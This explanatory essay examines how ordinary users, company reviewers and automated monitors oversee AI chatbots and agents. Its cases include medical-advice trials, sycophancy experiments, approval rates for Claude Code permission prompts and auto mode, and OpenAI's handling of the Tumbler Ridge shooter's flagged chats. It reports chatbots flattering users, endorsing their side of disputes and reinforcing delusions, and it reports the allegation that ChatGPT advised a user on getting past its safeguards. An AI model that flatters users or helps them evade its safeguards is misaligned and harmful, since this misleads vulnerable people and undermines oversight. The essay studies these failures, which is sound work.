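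The Raines' lawyers dismiss the new controls as "cosmetic" and argue that OpenAI should first restore an older rule under which ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm at all. A refusal would prevent a harmful reply without depending on anyone to read an alert, but it would not tell a parent that their child was in danger, so it is no substitute for involving another person. OpenAI could also have ChatGPT refuse requests for dangerous information while still offering support and alerting someone.

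### How many users are in danger

In 2025 OpenAI disclosed estimates of the percentage of its weekly users who show signs of a mental health crisis. *ChatGPT Adds ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature to Send Alerts When Conversations Get Dangerous*, a reposted press report, gives the figures. The right-hand column applies them to the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

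| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of self-harm or suicide | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 1,350,000 |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |

The groups may overlap, and the percentages may have changed since 2025. The percentages also depend on how well OpenAI recognises distress in what people write. Even so, the first row alone represents more people than most national health systems could contact in a week.

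If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each of those cases, the 1.35 million reviews would take 225,000 hours a week, the full working time of about 6,400 people on a 35-hour week. OpenAI describes its team as small, and it can stay small if the software passes on only the most serious cases or if few of the people in danger have a contact. If 1% of them had one, there would be about 13,500 reviews a week, which 64 people could handle.

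OpenAI has not made it easy to tell how many people the features protect. Its February 2026 update mentions "encouraging engagement from families" with parental controls but gives no number. Neither that update nor the Trusted Contact announcement reports how many alerts the company has sent, how often reviewers met the one-hour target or how many dangerous conversations the software missed. An outside researcher could test part of this with consenting adults who set up accounts, send agreed messages and record whether their contacts receive an alert.

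Enrolment is a particular concern because both features must be set up before a crisis. A parent has to link the account, and an adult has to choose a contact, who must accept. Isolated people may have nobody to nominate, and they may also rely most on a chatbot for company. California's law on companion chatbots does not solve this problem, because the referral it requires to a crisis service can be automatic.

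### Privacy and unsafe homes

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Leaving chat details out of alerts follows the same reasoning. But a contact who knows only that "self-harm came up" can't tell whether to call the next day or drive over immediately.

Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two people allege that OpenAI misled them about ChatGPT's privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. Trusted Contact partly addresses this objection because users choose to enrol and OpenAI explains that people will review serious cases. A teenager whose parents set up the link may have had much less choice.

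People could also be less honest if they know that someone might receive an alert. A user might avoid certain words, open a second account or move to a chatbot with no alerts. ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, which gives the user a chance to speak to that person first. That is probably the best outcome. But users can remove their contact at any time, and the announcement does not explain whether doing so after the warning would cancel the alert.

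Parental alerts can endanger teenagers who are at risk from their own parents. A girl whose father hits her may write to ChatGPT about suicide because of the abuse. If her father receives the alert, he may punish her or take away her phone, and with it her access to other help. A teenager who has hidden their sexuality from hostile parents faces a similar risk, even if the alert doesn't include any of the conversation, because the parents will ask what it was about.

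This is a strong reason to have a person check the alert before it goes out. A reviewer who could read the girl's messages might see that contacting her father would make things worse, but software that only scores the risk of self-harm would not. The reviewer would then need to know where she lived and have someone else to notify, such as a child protection service. Sending no alert would protect her from her father's reaction but leave her alone with the suicidal thoughts.

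Adults can avoid some of this by choosing a contact outside the home, although a controlling partner could pressure them into choosing that partner. Teenagers would benefit from the same choice, for example by naming an aunt or a school counsellor. OpenAI was exploring an emergency contact for teenagers in August 2025, but the Trusted Contact feature it released the following May is only for adults.

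## Experiments on ordinary users as checkers of AI

OpenAI's terms of use left Adam Raine to check what ChatGPT told him. He was 16 and in crisis, so his case is weak evidence about healthy adults who know that AI makes mistakes. Many AI products depend on such adults to notice errors. Researchers have tested how well people do this with medical questions, personal advice and software that asks permission before it acts.

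### Singapore's case for responsible users

An adult user sees every reply as it arrives and can stop at any time. If they also know what the system may do, how it tends to fail and who to ask for help, they seem to have most of what effective oversight requires.

Singapore has made a version of this idea official guidance. On 22 January 2026 its Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced a governance framework for AI agents, which can do such things as update a customer database or make a payment for a user. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes what organisations should do:

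- choose suitable tasks, and limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data
- define the important points at which a person must approve what the agent does
- test the agent and control which services it can reach
- enable "end-user responsibility" through transparency, education and training.

According to a legal guide on Mondaq, an organisation should tell end users what an AI agent may do, how it handles data and what they are responsible for. The organisation should also disclose that they are dealing with an agent and give them a way to reach a human. Users, in turn, should use the agent responsibly.

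This is a much better arrangement than a disclaimer, because the organisation has to prepare users and cannot rely on them alone. It suits employees best, because their employer can train them. The framework also says employers should make sure that staff keep their basic skills as agents take over entry-level tasks. Someone who uses an assistant at home may have nobody to train them. MDDI warns that people tend to over-trust an automated system that has worked well in the past, so it is not enough for users to know that errors are possible.

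### The Oxford trial of chatbots as medical assistants

The largest test of how well the public can use chatbots for medical decisions is a randomised trial by Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage. One described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another described a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted.

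The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain. Some used a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search or the National Health Service website. Participants had to name the likely condition in a medical scenario and choose what to do next, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots.

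| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). They seem to have done worse at naming the condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search tools were right more than 40% of the time, and that Mahdi considers the difference between them and the chatbot users statistically meaningful.

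The figures for the next step are the most relevant to oversight, because the chatbots were often wrong there. A participant who pasted in the whole scenario and followed the chatbot's advice would have been right about 56% of the time. A good overseer would have done better by rejecting some of the bad advice. The participants were right about 44% of the time.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. Participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbots sometimes gave misleading answers. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that participants often didn't know what information the chatbot needed and struggled to tell the good suggestions in its replies from the bad ones. Some participants ignored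 a correct diagnosis, which is also a failure of oversight.

Two participants asked GPT-4o about a scenario involving a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke in which blood fills the space around the brain. Both described a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get medical help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, advice that could have been fatal.

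The second participant could not have known that a different phrase would have changed the answer, because only someone who compared the two conversations could see that. Asking the question again in different words might have exposed the problem, but a patient with a migraine-like headache and a plausible explanation has little reason to try.

The participants were acting out a scenario. A person with real symptoms can feel how bad they are and may describe them more fully, although pain and fear could also make the description worse. The trial tested people with no particular preparation, which is how most people use chatbots. It did not compare them with trained users, so Singapore could still be right about what training achieves.

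*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots advise patients, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

Few people seem to check chatbots' health answers against other sources. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 cross-checked it, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. Thirty of the 63 followed the advice, which was also a lower rate than for those sources. Some may not have checked the answer because they never intended to act on it.

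### Whether newer chatbots do better

The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and current models are far more capable. But the 2024 models already identified relevant conditions in 95% of scenarios, so more medical knowledge could have raised that score only slightly. The models had much more room to improve at choosing the next step.

Recent results on that are mixed:

- Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models. The best model chose the right level of care 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall.
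- *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Some of these patients had diabetic ketoacidosis.
- *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that 2026 models scored higher when the questions resembled patients' messages than when they resembled an exam. Some of the reported failures may therefore come from the way researchers ask.

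These studies didn't have patients or members of the public talk with the chatbot, so they can't show whether a better model leads its user to a better decision. A Chinese trial might show this. According to its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, the trial compared AI assistance with internet search among 6,360 people, almost five times as many as in the Oxford trial, and finished in July 2025.

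The evidence is stronger for having the chatbot ask the questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of a Google chatbot on 13,917 Fitbit app users who reported their own symptoms. In one version the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average. Some asked the questions that doctors learn to ask and others chose their own, with similar results.

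This fits doctors' experience of taking histories, where a patient who doesn't know which details matter needs someone to ask for them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. The diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account agreed with the one they finally accepted for 66 of the patients.

The interview helps because the patient needs to know less, but it does not make the patient a better overseer. If the chatbot recommends the wrong thing, the patient is still poorly placed to notice. Breda and colleagues measured whether the chatbot's list included the correct diagnosis but did not measure what people did after reading it.

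### Flattery that feels like good advice

A person can sometimes check a medical answer with a doctor or a test. Advice about a quarrel with a friend is harder to check, and people are more easily pleased with it. Sycophancy is widespread in chatbots, and Grow's reviewers found it in coach.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared replies from 11 AI models with human advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

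Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how this affects people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 participants each had eight exchanges with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The table gives the difference in average ratings between the flattering and critical versions.

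| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they were | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants also trusted the flattering version more. Many did not recognise the flattery as a bias, since they called that version objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

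The researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, so neither gave a balanced opinion. They also deliberately used real conflicts that were ambiguous, and some participants may well have been in the right. The experiment shows that a chatbot's stance can change how people judge themselves, but not that people who used the critical chatbot judged themselves more accurately.

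The effects did not depend noticeably on how much participants used AI or on how many AI models they had heard of, so general familiarity with AI gave no clear protection. This is evidence against relying on informed adults. However, the number of models someone has heard of is a crude measure of knowledge, and proper training might help more.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested more directly whether people can spot this kind of agreement, using a more recent model. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who wanted to vent or get advice. It answered each post with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. The researchers separated three things a reply can do:

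- soothe, by comforting the writer
- reframe, by offering another way to see the situation
- endorse, by agreeing with the writer about who or what was to blame.

Both personas soothed more than the default did. The friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. Yet lay raters found the personas about equally helpful. By majority vote, they recognised only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified, and they correctly identified 86% of the replies that contained no endorsement.

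If 30 of 100 replies endorsed the user's view, lay readers would, at those rates, catch 18 of them, miss 12 and wrongly suspect about ten of the other 70. These readers were judging replies to strangers. Someone who is angry with their sister and reads that the anger is justified is probably less likely to notice the endorsement, although the study did not test this. Not every endorsement is harmful, since the sister may have behaved badly.

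A small medical study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), found the same gap. Five physicians saw clear differences between AI models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while ten laypeople rated all the models favourably. The laypeople tended to find a ChatGPT answer harder to understand when the physicians considered it more accurate and complete.

### When the user is in crisis

The participants in these experiments were mostly calm and had nothing urgent at stake. A person in crisis may also lack self-control, one of the four conditions of effective oversight. Someone who has not slept for two days may be unable to stop typing even though they know that the chatbot is unreliable and that a friend would answer the phone. A warning on the screen gives that person more information but does not restore their self-control.

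Chi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how distress changes a user's conversation with a chatbot. They compared posts by more than 14,000 people who had written in both venting and advice forums. When venting, these people used more all-or-nothing language and showed more distress. When asking for advice, they were more tentative and showed more signs of thinking a problem through. GPT-5.6 also endorsed the writer's view more often in reply to venting. A distressed user may therefore get more agreement when they are less inclined to question it. Venting is much milder than a crisis, and the study covered only the chatbot's first reply, so the effect over a long conversation in a crisis could be larger or smaller.

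A person with the delusion that their neighbours are spying on them will judge a chatbot's reply by whether it fits that belief. They will think the reply is accurate if the chatbot agrees, but may decide that the chatbot is part of the plot if it disagrees. Reading more carefully would not help, because they would still be checking the reply against the delusion.

Cheng and colleagues cite media reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions. The reports show that this is a serious possibility, but not how often it happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania doesn't answer these questions either, since people who are already ill also use ChatGPT. Researchers would need to follow people at risk over time and compare those who confide in chatbots with those who don't. The experiments on quarrels make reinforcement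 plausible, because even healthy people became surer of themselves when a chatbot agreed with them.

An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin even when severe hypoglycaemia has left the patient unable to act. A chatbot company can likewise build in protection that doesn't depend on the user, such as a pause or an alert to someone else. A user who agrees to this while well is sensibly deciding how much to rely on themselves later.

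### Assistants that ask for permission

AI agents give the user a more explicit role in oversight. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In its traditional mode, it asks the user to approve many of these actions before taking them, and the user can prevent each of those actions with one click.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and attributed this to "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of command-line users had also written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

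A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of requests, which is more than real users approve, while someone who never read anything would approve 100%. Similarly, young people who rarely override their pump's bolus calculator are not necessarily careless.

To judge how well users check an AI's requests, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks. Partway through, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it was testing. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused.

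Testers did worse in long sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. But fatigue can't be the main explanation for the misses, since testers missed about five in six even at the start. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment where they could lose nothing of their own. A programmer protecting their own company's database might do considerably better.

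Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was preparing to replace most of these requests with auto mode, in which software checks each action and blocks risky ones. That software stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only six that the software had let through, so adding them as a second check would have raised the total to 89.6%.

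Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August, and in October the company announced plans to extend it to most Claude apps. If the experiment is a fair guide, users will be safer with less human oversight. But Claude Code still returns to manual approval after the software has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The company had earlier acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

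### What changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users give the agent more autonomy than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. The Decoder, reporting on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, writes that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share is more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. These experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners.

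One reading is that experienced users have found a better way to supervise, which is to watch the work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong instead of approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the change in roughly these terms. If so, these users resemble a patient who learns to leave a pump alone while it is working.

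But these numbers could have other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, where there is more to correct. Users also have more opportunities to interrupt each turn when the agent works longer without asking. And many interruptions probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may just have changed their mind. An experiment with planted dangers would show whether experienced users catch more of them than beginners do.

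### Making checks easier

People do scrutinise some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual commands. Plans come up less often, and they concern what the user wants the agent to build, which the user understands and cares about. Many rejections may be about taste, so the figure does not show that users would spot a dangerous plan. Still, it is good evidence that the same people can pay attention when a request merits it. It also supports Singapore's advice to organisations to choose significant checkpoints for approval.

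Clearer answers should also help. *CARE-Bench* describes a user who writes only that they feel dizzy. The chatbot replies with home remedies, emergency warnings and, at the end, the questions it needs to ask. A dizzy person could easily miss them. If the reply were short and asked the questions straight away, the user would only have to answer them.

Sources are a more obvious aid to checking, and they can backfire. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with an AI model. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The study also examined cases in which the physician and the model disagreed:

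| | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

The citations made physicians more willing to follow the model whether or not it was right. On these figures, citations improve the final answers if the model is right in more than about 57% of such disagreements, so they are worth having with a good model. But the physicians became worse at catching the model's errors, which is an overseer's job. Patients, who know less medicine, may be no better at judging whether a source supports an answer.

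Users can also change how a chatbot responds. In the study by Chi and colleagues, a two-sentence instruction to answer as a licensed therapist reduced endorsement and produced more alternative views. The researchers gave the instruction through the system's settings, but a user could try something similar in the chat. The user would need to know about the problem beforehand and want a second opinion more than agreement.

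It is less clear that warnings or training work. Cheng and colleagues suggest disclaimers and training in how AI flatters people, but only as subjects for future research. Training works for people with insulin pumps, but they can also check the sensor with a blood test. A short course would not give chatbot users an equivalent way to check a chatbot's answers.

### Users' reports as evidence

Users can contribute to oversight even if most of them miss most errors. If only one in 100 users who encounter a fault notices and reports it, the company can expect about ten reports once 1,000 people have encountered it. Those reports can protect the next million users, though they come too late for many of the 1,000 who already encountered the fault.

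Something like this happened when an update to GPT-4o drew a public backlash for being "overly sycophantic", a phrase Cheng and colleagues quote. OpenAI's own checks had not stopped the update from being released. The backlash is consistent with the finding that people tend to like flattery, because a complaint can spread if a small minority finds the replies absurd and posts examples, whatever the average user thinks of them.

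Refusals can be as useful as complaints. To test auto mode, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user intended, and an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The software missed 17% of these, compared with 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The two sets contain different dangers, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but testing on the artificial cases alone would have made the software look more reliable. The people who refused were Anthropic employees, and ordinary users might have allowed more of the 52 actions.

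A report of what went wrong is much better evidence than a rating. Cheng and colleagues warn that developers train chatbots partly on what satisfies users in the moment. If people give higher ratings to replies that flatter them, their feedback can make the next version more sycophantic. A company that counts only ratings could conclude that users have checked the chatbot and found it excellent.

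Users also can't report faults they don't see. The participant who called the headache "terrible" had nothing to report, because the advice to lie down seemed reasonable. A client who is told that their friend is to blame may be grateful and see nothing to report. To find such faults, people have to compare many conversations, as Grow's clinicians did.

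## Tumbler Ridge and the company reviewers who saw the chats

Most users are poor at catching a chatbot's errors, and a user who is planning violence does not want to be stopped. The provider's staff, however, can read conversations that nobody else sees. In June 2025, reviewers at OpenAI read the chats of a user who had been describing gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada.

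### From the first flag to the shooting

Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days that June. Software flagged the conversations and passed them to reviewers. About a dozen employees then discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Some saw signs of real violence to come and urged senior managers to alert the police, but the managers decided against it.

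Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) once it learned of the attack.

### What OpenAI confirms and what others allege

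In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), confirms that an automated system detected the shooter's ChatGPT account and that people then reviewed it, both for a breach of the usage policy and for a possible referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", so it made no referral. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* quotes an earlier statement in which the company described the account as misused in "furtherance of violent activities".

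O'Leary writes that "we" did not identify such planning. "We" could mean the reviewers, their managers or the company as a whole, and much of the litigation is about which of these it was.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, and 30 more complaints followed on 2 September. Bond (2026) describes their allegations for the American broadcaster NPR in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The September plaintiffs also say that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the recommendation. They say that its head, Chris Lehane, or someone reporting to him made the decision, and that Altman approved it. They make this claim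 "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but can't yet prove it.

An amended complaint from December alleges that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no role. In court, OpenAI has also denied that Altman was involved or that the company was protecting its valuation. These denials don't settle whether the investigators recommended a referral, which the company's internal messages should show if the case reaches trial.

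### The test for calling the police

A company spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

The shooting came eight months after the review, so if "imminent" has its ordinary meaning, OpenAI may have applied its test correctly in June. The test suits a user who writes that they are on the way to a school with a gun, when the police have minutes to act. It works badly for someone whose intentions develop over months, even though the police, a doctor or a relative would have more time to intervene.

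OpenAI has since loosened the test. O'Leary says the company refined it with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and that such experts now help assess hard cases. Staff can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She writes that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

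That statement is easy to make after the event, and it would be more convincing if reviewers who did not know the outcome reached the same verdict on similar chats. But if O'Leary is right, the rule would have prevented a different result in June, however carefully the reviewers read the chats.

O'Leary dates the work with the experts to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the shooting. If so, reviewing recent bans would have brought this account back to someone's attention in time to act. She doesn't mention such a review. Whenever a test changes, re-examining the cases that narrowly failed the old one would take fairly little work, since staff have already read those conversations.

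### The second account

After the ban, the reviewers could no longer monitor the person behind the account. OpenAI has a system to detect banned users who return, but O'Leary admits that the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI then shared it with the police.

In the December complaint, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting past its safeguards and discussed firearms and mass-casualty planning. They say ChatGPT sent its last message on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". If that is accurate, either the automated monitor failed to flag the conversation despite its title, or nobody acted on the alert in time.

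A ban is a reasonable penalty for misusing a product but a weak response to possible violence, because the person loses access to the chatbot but still has their plans and any weapons. Clare, the mental health chatbot that blocked users in crisis, at least directed them to a helpline.

### Who could make the call

The people who read the chats and the people who could act on them were apparently different.

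| | What did they know of the chats in June 2025? | Could they bring in the police? | Did they have a legal duty to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers and investigators | They had read the flagged conversations | They could recommend it | No clear duty |
| OpenAI's managers | Whatever staff told them | Yes | The courts have yet to decide |
| The RCMP | Nothing from OpenAI | They were the police | They could not act on chats they had not seen |

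OpenAI employees urged managers to call the RCMP, which they would not have needed to do if they could have called themselves. But The Decoder describes OpenAI's reviewers as able to bring in law enforcement when there is an immediate risk, so they may have had more formal power than they had in practice.

The staff who wanted to call the police met three of the four conditions of effective oversight, since they had the knowledge, the right intentions and control over their own actions. They lacked the fourth, the power to change the outcome, beyond closing the account. By Sterz and colleagues' account of moral responsibility, the managers bear more responsibility than the staff, provided that they understood what the reviewers had found. The allegation about public relations concerns the managers' intentions, since someone worried about headlines might decide against calling the police for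 reasons unrelated to the danger.

An employee could have phoned the RCMP without permission, but they would have had to risk their job and disclose a stranger's private conversations on their own judgment. A company that relies on employees to take that risk has not given anyone the role of overseer.

Privacy law probably did not prevent the call, since OpenAI refers other users to the police when they meet its test.

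### The therapist's duty to warn

The nearest legal model for a duty to call comes from a killing in California in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and released him. The psychologist's superior then ordered that no one take further steps to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

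Her parents sued the university. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that a therapist can have a duty to warn the person in danger. The court reheard the case and in 1976 replaced this with a broader duty to protect. A therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

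The duty has limits. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender in custody had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one. The county released him and he killed a five-year-old boy. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. California's legislature later wrote a similar limit into its law on therapists, who are generally liable only if a patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person.

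Superiors apparently stopped both Poddar's psychologist and OpenAI's reviewers from taking the matter further. But the psychologist had already called the police and knew Poddar in person.

### The argument in court

British Columbia announced its own suit in the federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected their review team's advice to contact the RCMP, and that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, CTV). It argues that the company took on the risk of whatever followed by staying silent. The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter.

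OpenAI answers that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the phrase, relying on TechCrunch for this part of the filing. The company also says that more than 10,000 messages do not mention the school or any plaintiff, and that ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

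OpenAI has the stronger argument on the narrow question of a therapist's duty. ChatGPT's users have no clinician, and if the messages named nobody, even a therapist might not have been liable under California law. The refusal counts help the company less. They suggest that ChatGPT often declined to assist her, but also that the software detected something wrong hundreds of times. If many of the refusals came after June, no reviewer was watching the account when they happened.

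The plaintiffs can win without a court treating OpenAI like a therapist. Under American negligence law, people who volunteer to protect others sometimes have a duty to do it carefully. OpenAI had chosen to look for dangerous users, employed people to assess them and set a rule for when to tell the police. A court might still decline to apply this duty to OpenAI, for example because nobody in Tumbler Ridge was relying on its review. Law360 reports that in the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the shooter planned. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where staff had discussed calling the police.

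The plaintiffs would also have to show that a call to the police would have made a difference. The RCMP might have visited her home, found nothing illegal and left. Or they might have connected the report with other information and kept her away from guns. British Columbia's phrase "could have prevented" is reasonable, but a jury would need evidence of what the police would have done.

A ruling against OpenAI might lead companies to review fewer conversations, because they could avoid a duty to act on what they read by reading less. A law that required companies to report threats would therefore also have to require them to look for threats, and set some standard for how.

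Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has not yet ruled on any of this, and the hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss is scheduled for 11 February 2027. OpenAI has also argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, firearms regulation and schools. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI made its decision in the United States.

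### Who can make OpenAI explain itself

When the RCMP sought a court order for data from the shooter's accounts, it said in a March filing that OpenAI was not under investigation, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating, and OpenAI is challenging in court an order to hand over documents (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). Sharma says the company also refused the province's request for the chats.

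The lawsuits have so far produced more disclosure. On 3 December Judge Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal the excerpts in the court papers and allowed redactions only for instructions on making weapons and for references to third parties. In a letter to a local newspaper, Altman had already apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

In June 2025, no Canadian statute clearly required a chatbot company to report a violent conversation. Two bills that would have regulated AI systems and online platforms, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and the Online Harms Act, had lapsed when the parliamentary session ended that January. O'Leary's letter contains voluntary commitments, including a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the software's thresholds. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told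 NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

### The case against a low threshold

A rule for when a company should call the police has to cover every user who writes about violence, including novelists, gamers, frightened people and teenagers trying to be shocking. That makes the rule difficult to write, even if it seems obvious after a shooting that the company should have called.

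In an invented example, 90 of the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in 2026 are planning an attack. OpenAI's software and staff find 81 of them, and wrongly refer one in 100,000 of the other users to the police. The police would receive about 9,080 reports, of which about one in 112 would be real. If OpenAI cut its false reports by 90%, about one in 12 would be real. Police who receive many false reports, such as ones about short stories, may be slow to respond to a real one.

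A false report can do serious harm. Armed officers at the door may terrify someone who is psychotic or suicidal, and the encounter can turn violent. In June 2020 a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check. In some countries a report could also expose a user to a government that punishes dissent or homosexuality.

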